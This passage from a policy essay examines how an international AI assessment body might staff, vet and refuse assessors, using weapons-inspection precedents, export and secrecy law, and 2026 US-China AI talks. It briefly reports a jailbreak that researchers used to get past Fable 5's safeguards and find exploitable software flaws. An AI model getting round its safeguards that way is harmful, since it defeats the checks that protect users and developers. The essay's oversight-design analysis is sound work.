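Some of the exchange was unavoidable, since Russian experts could not assess an Iraqi missile engine for UNSCOM without seeing it. The United States supplied U-2 surveillance flights worth about $7 million a year, and its officials knew what the aircraft photographed. In Bahrain, where inspectors gathered before flying to Iraq, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway that offered maps, cameras and secure meeting rooms. UNSCOM let each chief inspector decide whether to use it and whether to talk to its staff on the way home. From 1994, Israeli experts also met UNSCOM's specialists and helped them understand how Iraq's security services worked.

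Duelfer acknowledged that UNSCOM had collected signals as well as photographs, to see how Iraqi officials reacted to inspections. He saw no difference in principle between the two, but the Security Council did not want to be involved in collecting signals. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes. Buchanan doubted that governments would ever again share secrets with the UN as freely as they had with UNSCOM.

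Iraq had been complaining for years that UNSCOM served a few hostile states. Buchanan conceded that its teams had "what might be termed a bias" towards English-speaking Western countries, which he attributed to those countries having the experts and being willing to lend them. Many other governments refused UNSCOM's requests for experts, and China began to offer them only in about 1997. In October 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors. Russia's commissioner then proposed replacing the single American deputy chairman with five, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but the proposal failed. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and never returned.

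#### The case for borrowed staff

Duelfer thought critics blamed secondment for too much. UNSCOM had usually asked governments for particular people or skills, and he was not surprised that missile experts worked in defence establishments, since, he said, "the Red Cross doesn't have these things."

People on the UN payroll leaked too. In 1995 UNSCOM's chairman went to Jordan to interview Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had fled there. When Kamel learned that the translator was Syrian, he demanded that the man leave the room. Kamel explained that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer was not sure that this was the same man, but he later became certain that Iraq was paying someone else on the UN payroll.

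Duelfer also found seconded staff easier to remove. UNSCOM could call a government and have its inspector sent home in two days. To dismiss a UN employee, it had to prove its case through an appeal, and its evidence might come from a defector it could not name. He said managers ended up moving suspects away from sensitive information instead.

Like prosecution, quick removal deters only inspectors who act against their own government's wishes. The US government would hardly have disciplined an American inspector for giving it too much information.

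### UNMOVIC's own employees

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its organizational plan (United Nations, 2000, S/2000/292) made most of the staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could use experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. It would also keep a roster of outside specialists, who would train in advance and receive UN contracts when it called them up.

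#### Expertise and speed

By the time of the plan, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those who remained had to compete for the new posts, and UNMOVIC eventually kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. It trained all its inspectors for several weeks, whereas UNSCOM had trained only its chief inspectors, for three days in Bahrain. Its roster drew on more than 50 countries.

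Few people had worked on chemical or biological weapons because only a handful of states had ever produced them in bulk, and UNMOVIC could not create that expertise itself. It had planned to rotate staff between inspecting sites and analysing the results, but once inspections began, managers of the two groups competed for the same experienced people. UNMOVIC thought that more time might have solved this.

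The speed of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC is difficult to compare, because UNMOVIC spent more than two years waiting for Iraq to let it in and used the delay to recruit, train and write procedures. It then worked quickly, making 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003. UNSCOM had started from nothing within weeks. An AI body asked to assess a new model in a few days would need to have its staff trained and its procedures written beforehand.

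Preparation did not include thorough vetting. As inspections started in November 2002, The Washington Post reported that the UN had not run a background check on an American munitions analyst it had hired. The newspaper had found details of his private life that he had not hidden but that embarrassed the UN. He offered to resign, but Blix refused. A seconded expert would probably have gone through his government's checks first. UNMOVIC had removed governments from the selection of its staff without replacing their vetting, the one part of selection they had done well.

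#### Intelligence

Blix wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence and receive none in return. UNMOVIC bought most of its equipment, as well as commercial satellite images, which by then showed objects 60 centimetres across. It still used American U-2 and French Mirage flights free of charge, and it followed up tips from governments about underground sites and mobile laboratories.

In February 2004 The New York Times reported that the CIA had withheld from the UN information on 21 of the 105 Iraqi sites that the agency most suspected. UNMOVIC's staffing may have had little to do with this, since intelligence agencies also withhold information to protect their sources. But it fits Buchanan's expectation that governments would not share intelligence as generously as they had in the early 1990s. An AI body that sent nothing back to governments would probably receive less from those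 that knew most.

#### Iraqi acceptance

UNMOVIC believed that the mix of nationalities helped, and that Iraq could no longer accuse every team of a hidden agenda. But even with Blix's new employment rules in place, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. In October 2000 Duelfer said he would be astonished if it ever got in. Iraq relented in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In a January 2003 speech, Saddam Hussein still claimed that the inspectors were doing intelligence work.

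#### What else had changed

UNMOVIC's own verdict was that hiring staff on UN contracts was the better option, chiefly because people doubt the loyalty of staff whom governments supply. It was judging its own policy, however, and the policy was one of many differences between the two bodies:

- UNMOVIC had a secure budget. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) explains that it came from a small share of Iraq's oil sales. UNSCOM had begged for money until 1996.
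- It owned more of its equipment, trained everyone and separated analysis from field operations.
- American forces were gathering in the Gulf, which gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate.
- It inspected for less than four months, so journalists and defectors had far less time to uncover leaks than in UNSCOM's seven years.

UNSCOM's last years allow a rough comparison. After 1996 it also received oil money, more than it needed according to Buchanan, but it kept borrowing staff and Iraq's accusations grew worse. Independent funding was evidently not enough to restore its reputation. UN contracts might not have been enough either, because the Security Council was also becoming divided over Iraq. Hatt traces UNSCOM's decline to that split, and Duelfer said much the same.

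UN contracts seem to have made UNMOVIC harder to discredit. It is unknown whether they also reduced leaks, because nobody has published a count of leaks from UNSCOM or UNMOVIC. The reports of spying that damaged UNSCOM also concerned American equipment, aircraft and analysts outside UNSCOM, and a UN employee could have carried the same listening device into Baghdad. An AI body that hired its own assessors but ran its tests on computers supplied by one state's intelligence agency would face the same suspicion.

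### Recruiting AI specialists

An AI body would have a worse version of UNMOVIC's recruitment problem, because the few people it could hire are also expensive. Many AI companies pay far more than any public employer, and the UN bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. The body would not need researchers at that level to mark biology tests, but people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities could also earn much more elsewhere.

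Their skills also go out of date quickly. Taylor (2004), a former UNSCOM commissioner and chief inspector, addressed a similar problem with biotechnology in *Building on the Experience*. He proposed a small permanent UN staff to preserve knowledge of procedures and politics, joined as needed by scientists from industry and universities, whom the UN would replace regularly as their fields moved on. The same division makes sense for AI. A technique for getting round a model's safeguards may be useless in a year, but an assessor who remembers what a developer previously disclosed and left out becomes more valuable with experience.

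#### Fixed terms

Contracts of three to five years would bring in new people at about the right rate. The OPCW already limits most of its staff to seven years in total. But short contracts give influence to whoever decides on renewal. UNMOVIC liked that its chairman could let weak staff go when their contracts expired. A powerful state could press an AI body's director not to renew the contract of an assessor it found troublesome. The loyalty dismissals showed how little protection temporary UN staff had.

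A longer, non-renewable term would protect assessors better. It would also leave every assessor looking for a new job in her last year, probably at one of the companies whose models she was assessing. If she told the body which companies she was negotiating with, it could take her off cases involving them.

#### Paid leave from companies

A company could lend a researcher to the body and keep paying her. The body would get current skills that it could not otherwise afford, much as UNSCOM got missile engineers. It would also have the problem UNSCOM had with staff lent by governments. She would expect to return to the company, her colleagues there would be curious about rival models, and the value of her shares might depend on her findings. Keeping her away from her employer's models would not be enough, because a harsh finding against a competitor could also enrich her.

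Unpaid leave would be safer, with the body paying the employee and the company promising only to keep her job open and freezing any shares she had not yet received. Some people would accept a large pay cut for a year, especially if they were worried about AI risks, but recruiting mainly from that group could expose the body to accusations of bias. A levy on all the companies it assessed could narrow the pay gap. UNMOVIC is a partial precedent, because Iraq's oil revenue paid for the inspections and Iraq had no say in choosing the inspectors.

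#### Limits on later employment

The body could also bar assessors from joining a company they had assessed for a period after they leave. The UN bars its procurement staff from working for suppliers they dealt with until a year after they leave. For AI assessors the ban would have to be short, because two years away from the field could make a specialist hard to employ. The body would probably have to pay them during the ban.

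The body could enforce the ban more easily with money than with lawsuits. California, where several leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a court there might ignore the ban. The body could instead hold back part of an assessor's pay until the waiting period ended. A wealthy company could compensate her for the loss, so the agreement would have to require states to forbid their companies from doing this.

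A waiting period would do little to restrain a seconded expert, because he never leaves his employer. His government might promise to keep him off its AI projects for two years, but only that government could check whether he was advising his colleagues in the meantime.

An AI body should therefore divide the work by what each job requires people to see. Career staff on long contracts should read the full transcripts, and the body should have enough of them to avoid UNMOVIC's trouble securing experienced people. Specialists on a roster could answer narrow questions, such as whether a particular laboratory step would work, without seeing the rest of the file. The body would have to train and vet them in advance, even though rules like Britain's bar speculative clearances. Seconded government scientists could help write test questions and train the permanent staff, which would use much of their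 knowledge while showing them very little about a rival's models.

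## The right to refuse an assessor, and limits on access by nationality

Whoever vets and employs the assessors, the state holding the evidence still has to let them read its files. In weapons inspections, rival states have handled the same problem by giving the inspected state the right to refuse individual inspectors. That state can check each name against its own intelligence files and reject anyone it fears, so it does not have to trust whoever did the vetting.

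### Refusal between two rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each country sent its own inspectors to the other. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched the trucks that left it, while inspectors from Moscow did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The paper examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and finds that two-country treaties used this kind of mutual inspection 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used an international institution's inspectors about 47 percent of the time.

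The Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, has published the INF inspection protocol. It set out these steps:

1. Within a day of the treaty taking effect, each country gave the other lists of resident inspectors, visiting inspectors and aircrew, with no more than 200 names on each. All the inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them.
2. The other country had 20 days to reply. It could strike out any resident inspector it found unacceptable, without giving a reason. For visiting inspectors it had to notify its agreement to each name, and the protocol did not spell out what would happen if it disagreed.
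3. It then issued visas, valid for at least two years, to the people it had accepted.
4. It could later have an inspector struck off for breaking the inspection rules, for ever committing a crime on its territory, or because it had once expelled that person.

No outside body could overrule a refusal. Each side had to be careful about refusals because its own inspectors needed the other's approval. If the Soviet Union had rejected every American inspector, the United States could have rejected every Soviet one, and neither could have checked the other's factories.

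The two countries narrowed the right in START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under its inspection rules, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, a country could object to a visiting inspector only if it had indicted, convicted or expelled that person, but it could reject any resident monitor it found unacceptable. Monitors had far more time than visitors to learn things and meet people, which may be why the countries kept more power to refuse them. An AI agreement could similarly let states freely refuse the career staff who read full transcripts, but require specific grounds for refusing a specialist who answers one question about a laboratory step.

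Refusal also worked under the INF Treaty because inspectors saw so little. Escorts accompanied them, and they could examine a missile only from the outside. On most short visits, only the inspected country could take photographs, which it did at the inspectors' request. The protocol barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without permission from the country that had sent them, but it did not stop them from reporting to that country. Each government could accept this because a rival gained little from measuring the outside of a missile. An AI assessor has to read the dangerous material, so accepting the wrong person would do much more harm.

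### Refusing international inspectors

International inspectorates propose their own staff to each member state, which can reject them. The table compares the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, its Additional Protocol, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. For the Additional Protocol, the table uses the US government's explanation of its own version in the article-by-article analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

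| | IAEA safeguards agreement | IAEA Additional Protocol (US version) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to refuse | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
| If the state does not answer | No appointment | Counts as acceptance | Counts as acceptance |
| Reasons for refusal | None needed | None needed | Optional |
| Removing someone later | At any time | At any time | At any time, with 30 days' delay, but not from a team for an inspection already announced |
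| If a state keeps refusing | Director General may refer it to the Board | As under the safeguards agreement | Director General must refer it to the Executive Council if refusals hamper the work |

Under the safeguards agreement a state can block an inspector by not replying, much as American officials blocked William Hinton's UN job by leaving his file unprocessed. The Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention do not allow this. The Additional Protocol also requires the state to issue a visa within a month of a request, so that it cannot accept an inspector and then delay his visa.

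The safeguards against mass refusal are weaker. By 1961 the IAEA had a rule that its Director General could take repeated refusals to the Board of Governors if they would impede inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a requirement that states accept enough inspectors for them to rotate. But neither the IAEA Board nor the Convention's Executive Council can make a state admit a particular person. They can only put pressure on the state, and their member governments may be friendly to it.

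These refusals are also tied to territory. An inspector whom Japan rejected under the Chemical Weapons Convention could still inspect plants in Brazil. A territorial limit would be too narrow for AI evidence, which can be sent as a file. A rejected assessor would have to be kept away from the file wherever the international body held it, including at its headquarters. An AI body would need something closer to the chemical weapons inspectorate's rule that a state gets 30 days' notice before an employee sees confidential information about that state.

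Under its Additional Protocol, the United States can also exclude the IAEA from places and information of direct national security significance. Elsewhere it can manage access by covering equipment, logging off computers or, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site. A government with these powers has less reason to worry about who the inspectors are. An AI body could not accept such a broad exclusion, because the material the government most wanted to hide would often be the evidence the body needed.

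### Iran and its most experienced inspectors

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but protested that Iran had used the right in a way that seriously affected the agency's work. Iran had also barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it.

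Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, confirmed the 2023 withdrawals, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He accused the United States and three European countries of abusing a meeting of the IAEA's Board for political purposes. His complaint was about those governments, so replacing the inspectors with equally qualified people would not have addressed it.

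Iran did the most damage by removing the inspectors who knew its enrichment plants best, while many other approved inspectors remained on its list. A rule requiring states to accept a sufficient number of inspectors would not have prevented this.

The Board could not reverse the decision. In June 2024 it called on Iran to restore the inspectors. That November, facing another critical resolution, Iran said it would consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. It was now bargaining with a right meant to protect it from untrustworthy individuals. The Board passed the resolution, and Iran did not accept the inspectors.

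Far more serious losses of access followed, for other reasons. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel began attacking nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025), but another war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month for breaching its nuclear obligations.

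*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. The agency still cannot say what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a bomb. It lost track of the uranium because of air strikes and Iran's wider refusal to cooperate, which the inspectors Iran rejected in 2023 could not have prevented. Still, people who remembered the plants well would presumably be useful now in working out where the uranium went.

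### Making refusal work for AI assessors

An AI body could ask each evidence-holding state to review the list of assessors once a year and treat silence as acceptance, since even 20 days would be too long to wait once a model had arrived.

The agreement could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on a state removing inspectors once it knows an inspection is coming. That would stop a government from waiting to see who had been assigned and then rejecting the toughest assessor. But the ban could force a state to admit someone it had just discovered was a spy. The agreement could allow an emergency objection if the developer did not release the model until a replacement in the same specialism had finished the assessment. An objection without good cause would then delay the government's own company.

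Negotiators might want to require reasons for refusals, as START did for visiting inspectors. This would be difficult with assessors, because the best reason for a refusal will often come from an intelligence source. The Dutch intelligence service chose to publish what it knew about Cherkasov, but a government that was still watching a suspect would not. A limit on unexplained refusals would avoid this problem. For instance, a state might be allowed to reject a quarter of the assessors in each specialism without explanation, and have to explain any further refusals to a small committee. Counting by specialism matters because of what Iran did. If the body had only six people who could judge a pathogen protocol, a state could cripple the body's biological work by refusing those six from a list of two hundred.

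Refusal could also influence the assessors who remained. Many of the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so an assessor rejected by both countries would have little to do. Fear of this could discourage assessors from reporting that a developer had hidden something. The body could reduce this pressure by keeping refusals confidential and guaranteeing refused assessors' salaries for the rest of their contracts, which would be much easier with career staff than with specialists on short assignments.

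### Documents that only some nationalities could read

The right of refusal applies to individual assessors. When a document could help more countries build weapons, international bodies have sometimes limited access by nationality instead, letting only people from states that already had the knowledge read it.

In December 2003 Libya gave up its secret nuclear weapons programme. It had obtained plans for a nuclear warhead from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA needed to know what the plans contained, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty's other members have promised not to acquire such weapons or seek help in making them. The agency therefore let only a few inspectors from nuclear-weapon states examine the plans, and it put the documents under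 seal. In January 2004 the plans were flown to the United States.

Press reports identified the design as Chinese and from the 1960s. American officials may therefore have learned something about a rival's warhead, but it was an old one, and the United States already knew how to build better weapons. The restriction worked because the readers' governments had little to gain from seeing the design.

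In December 2002, Iraq handed over a declaration of its weapons programmes that ran to nearly 12,000 pages. The Security Council had planned to let the inspectors remove dangerous material before any of its members saw the text. Within days it dropped this plan, and the United States received a full copy and duplicated it for the other permanent members. The five permanent members are also the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The ten elected members had to wait for an edited version, and Norway and Syria objected to this unequal treatment.

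The editing also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Some were from the permanent members' countries, so those governments had an interest in omitting them that was unrelated to preventing the spread of weapons. The Berlin newspaper Die Tageszeitung soon published names from the full text. If only the United States and China could read the complete AI evidence, other members would have similar reasons to doubt what the two countries left out, and the evidence could still leak.

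### Similar models with different weaknesses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states qualified by exploding a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Negotiators would have trouble writing a similar cutoff for AI, because a country could reach the required level a few months after they signed. Someone would also have to assess a state's models to find out whether it qualified, and the state might not want to show them to anyone before it was admitted.

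Limiting access by nationality carries over best to biological evidence. Suppose an American model explains a difficult step in producing a pathogen. A Chinese government scientist who works on biological defence may already know the step, and her government would gain little from reading the answer. For an assessor from a country with no such expertise, the same transcript might contain something new. Access would depend on the state's knowledge of biology, so a country could qualify without having an advanced AI model.

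It applies poorly to weaknesses in a particular model. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example. Researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak to find software flaws and produce code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic's testing showed that less capable models could reproduce the results, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Another state with a model of that level would have learned little from the list of flaws, but it would have learned how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, which it could not have discovered by studying its own model.

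An assessor's government may be more dangerous if it has a similar model, because it would have the engineers to exploit a jailbreak quickly and the computing power to train on a rival's transcripts. An assessor from Norway or Kenya would pose less of this risk, but a rule modelled on the Libyan case would exclude her and admit one from a country with a similar model.

Fixing a weakness also removes much of the danger. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a safeguard that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. A body could therefore withhold the exact wording of a jailbreak, or the details of a software flaw, from assessors of rival states until the developer had fixed the weakness. In the meantime those assessors would see which tests the model had failed, while a colleague from a third country checked the full record. Waiting for a fix would not work for a pathogen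 protocol, which no developer can repair.

### The June 2026 licence requirement

Export law can stop an assessor whom every state has accepted. On 12 June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its more restricted sister model, Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not block only foreign users at short notice.

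The order relied on American export rules that depend on a person's legal status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that these rules do not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Releasing controlled technology to anyone else in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

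Vetting makes no difference to this test. A scientist born in China with American permanent residence could have kept using Fable 5. A British scientist who had passed Developed Vetting could not have used it without a licence, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release. An employer that screens a person's contacts under section 126.18 of the American arms regulations can at least consider how that person has behaved.

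An AI body would first have trouble running tests, because foreign assessors could not send prompts to the model. It might also have trouble sharing the evidence. If the licence requirement also covered records, the body would need permission for an American assessor to show a transcript to her Brazilian colleague, even at an office in The Hague.

The law probably does not reach that far. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely without receiving its source code is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. According to Harvard Law Review, it is hard to see how a user who only receives a model's answers has received its technology, though access to the weights would probably count. One legal scholar has suggested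 that individual answers might be controlled if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. That theory would matter to assessors because it might cover a transcript about producing a dangerous pathogen.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Members of Congress had already written to the department, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) describes the order as a significant new use of export powers. But a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey first and let others argue about the law, as Anthropic did.

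The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Spencer Fane notes that the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

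The department has since used a different test for computing power. Its November 2026 rule covers remote access to advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Whether a supplier needs a licence depends largely on whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau, China or certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule does not cover AI models. If the government applied the same test to them, an AI body based in Geneva could employ a Chinese professor without a licence, though borrowing her from a company in Shenzhen might still require one.

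### Chinese secrecy and export law

Chinese law could block foreign assessors just as firmly. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets. Foreigners who need to know state secrets for their work for a Chinese institution can see them only under government rules. If officials classified the results of a biological test on a Chinese model, the developer could not give them to a foreign assessor, however thoroughly the international body had vetted that person.

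China's Export Control Law of 2020 resembles the American rules on deemed exports. It applies when controlled items, including technical data, leave the country, and also when a Chinese citizen or organization supplies them to a foreign person or organization. Because the law covers citizens, a Chinese member of the body's career staff who discussed a Chinese model with her foreign colleagues could risk prosecution when she went home, even if she owed her duty only to the international body.

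Two other laws add to the uncertainty. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An AI inspectorate might not count as such an agency, but a Chinese company would probably want to ask first. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 protects documents and data related to national security, even those not classified as state secrets. A developer could therefore have trouble knowing in advance what it was allowed to show inspectors.

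### The exemption an agreement would need

Under international law, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. This rule gives other governments grounds for complaint, but it would not protect an employee of Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory from prosecution at home. Each state would have to change its own rules before the first assessment.

American export rules already include an exception for certain items that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate need for their work. The June 2026 exemption for Mythos 5 is another useful model, because it listed trusted organizations and covered their foreign employees without naming each one. An exemption for an AI body would need to go further:

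- It should cover the specialists on the body's roster, seconded experts and interpreters, who may not be employees.
- It should cover tests, transcripts, scoring guides and discussions among staff of different nationalities, in any country where the body works.
- It should protect the developer and the assessor from prosecution for sharing evidence as the agreement allows.
- It should continue to apply if the government imposes new controls on a model, unless the government gives notice and the other parties have a chance to respond.

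A letter from a cabinet secretary could not provide the last of these, because a successor could quickly withdraw it. Congress would probably have to enact the exemption, and China would need to bind its secrecy and export authorities in a similar way.

Neither government is likely to give up its legal controls unless it can still keep out the people it fears. The right of refusal could provide that assurance. Each government would then decide on named assessors in advance instead of requiring a licence for everyone with a foreign passport. A government determined to obstruct the body could still classify the evidence, so the exemption would have to cover secrecy law as well as export law.

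## Which arrangement the United States and China could accept

Neither government has much reason to write such an exemption until it agrees to let foreigners examine hazardous AI evidence. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to share test results.

### The dialogue since September 2026

At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The AI discussion took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related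 issues* (2026).

Later that week, while Xi Jinping was in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. They differ mainly in vocabulary, because the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In them, both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

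In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

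Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

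On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of these reports from Shenzhen mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents may meet again in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

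Nothing agreed so far requires either country to vet the other's people. Under the incident channel, the government sending an alert decides what to put in it, and the officials who receive it already hold their own country's clearance. Sharing test methods is nearly as safe if both sides leave out the marking schemes. Vetting will matter once one government wants to check the other's results. It would be hardest for the military understanding, since checking that could mean looking inside a rival's command systems.

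### What each government has said about access

Neither government stated a policy in these remarks on admitting foreign assessors to its laboratories, but their positions on related questions suggest that both would be reluctant.

In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the dialogue with China, is therefore also helping to restrict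 its access to computing power. In June the administration had gone further, briefly requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models.

Xi's reported remarks were about risk and human control. China has also courted other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can study the model without China's permission. China would therefore give up less secrecy by letting assessors examine those models than would a country whose companies keep their weights secret. It would still have to show assessors its unreleased models and its developers' own test records, and its secrecy laws could cover both.

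Suspicion of Chinese intelligence was also high in Washington. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 after confirming a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspect of working for China. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets had been compromised. An American official who proposed that month to admit Chinese assessors would have struggled to find allies in Congress.

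### The 2025 draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require permission for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The researchers describe these thresholds as guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

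#### Staffing

The Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General and could recall them. The council would act by consensus, so both rivals would have to accept the person, and either could presumably block a second term. Each could also veto the body's decisions. Council members would pay for the body's regular budget.

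The inspectors with the most power would represent the two governments. A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side could withhold it or demand changes. The United States and China would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organizations. Their officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, possibly with an observer from the researcher's own government.

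#### Secrecy

The draft relies on controlling what inspectors can do with the material:

- The body's staff would see training code and data under supervision, and the host state would log their access and guard against copying.
- Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the training facility.
- Sensitive sites could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access.
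- Reports on research restrictions would keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible.

Scher and colleagues recognize that treating sites differently might look unfair. Doing so would also give each government a reason to call its most important sites sensitive.

Their articles on the body, training and research do not specify who would investigate inspectors' backgrounds or whether a host country could reject an inspector. An American inspector at a Chinese data centre would presumably hold whatever clearance Washington required. Negotiators could fill the gap with refusal rules from arms control treaties.

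#### Sharing with the two capitals

The body would give Washington and Beijing information about declared training runs so that each could check them itself. It could also ask for copies of a model during training and for the finished model. The Executive Council could share sensitive information with other states it invited to its discussions, so those states would depend on the two rivals for what they learned.

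This arrangement would reduce the need for vetting. If both governments receive the information officially, an assessor gains little by passing it home in secret, and nobody has to rely on the assessor's loyalty to the body. But each government would openly share some of the information it had feared a spy would take.

That concession would be easier to make under this agreement than under most others. Scher and colleagues want both countries to stop building more capable models, so neither could lawfully use what it learned to pull ahead. They still list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's lead among the plan's drawbacks. If an agreement limited only dangerous abilities, companies could keep competing, and a rival could train a better model on the transcripts it received. The United States would probably reject the draft's sharing terms in that case.

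### Five arrangements and what each rival would concede

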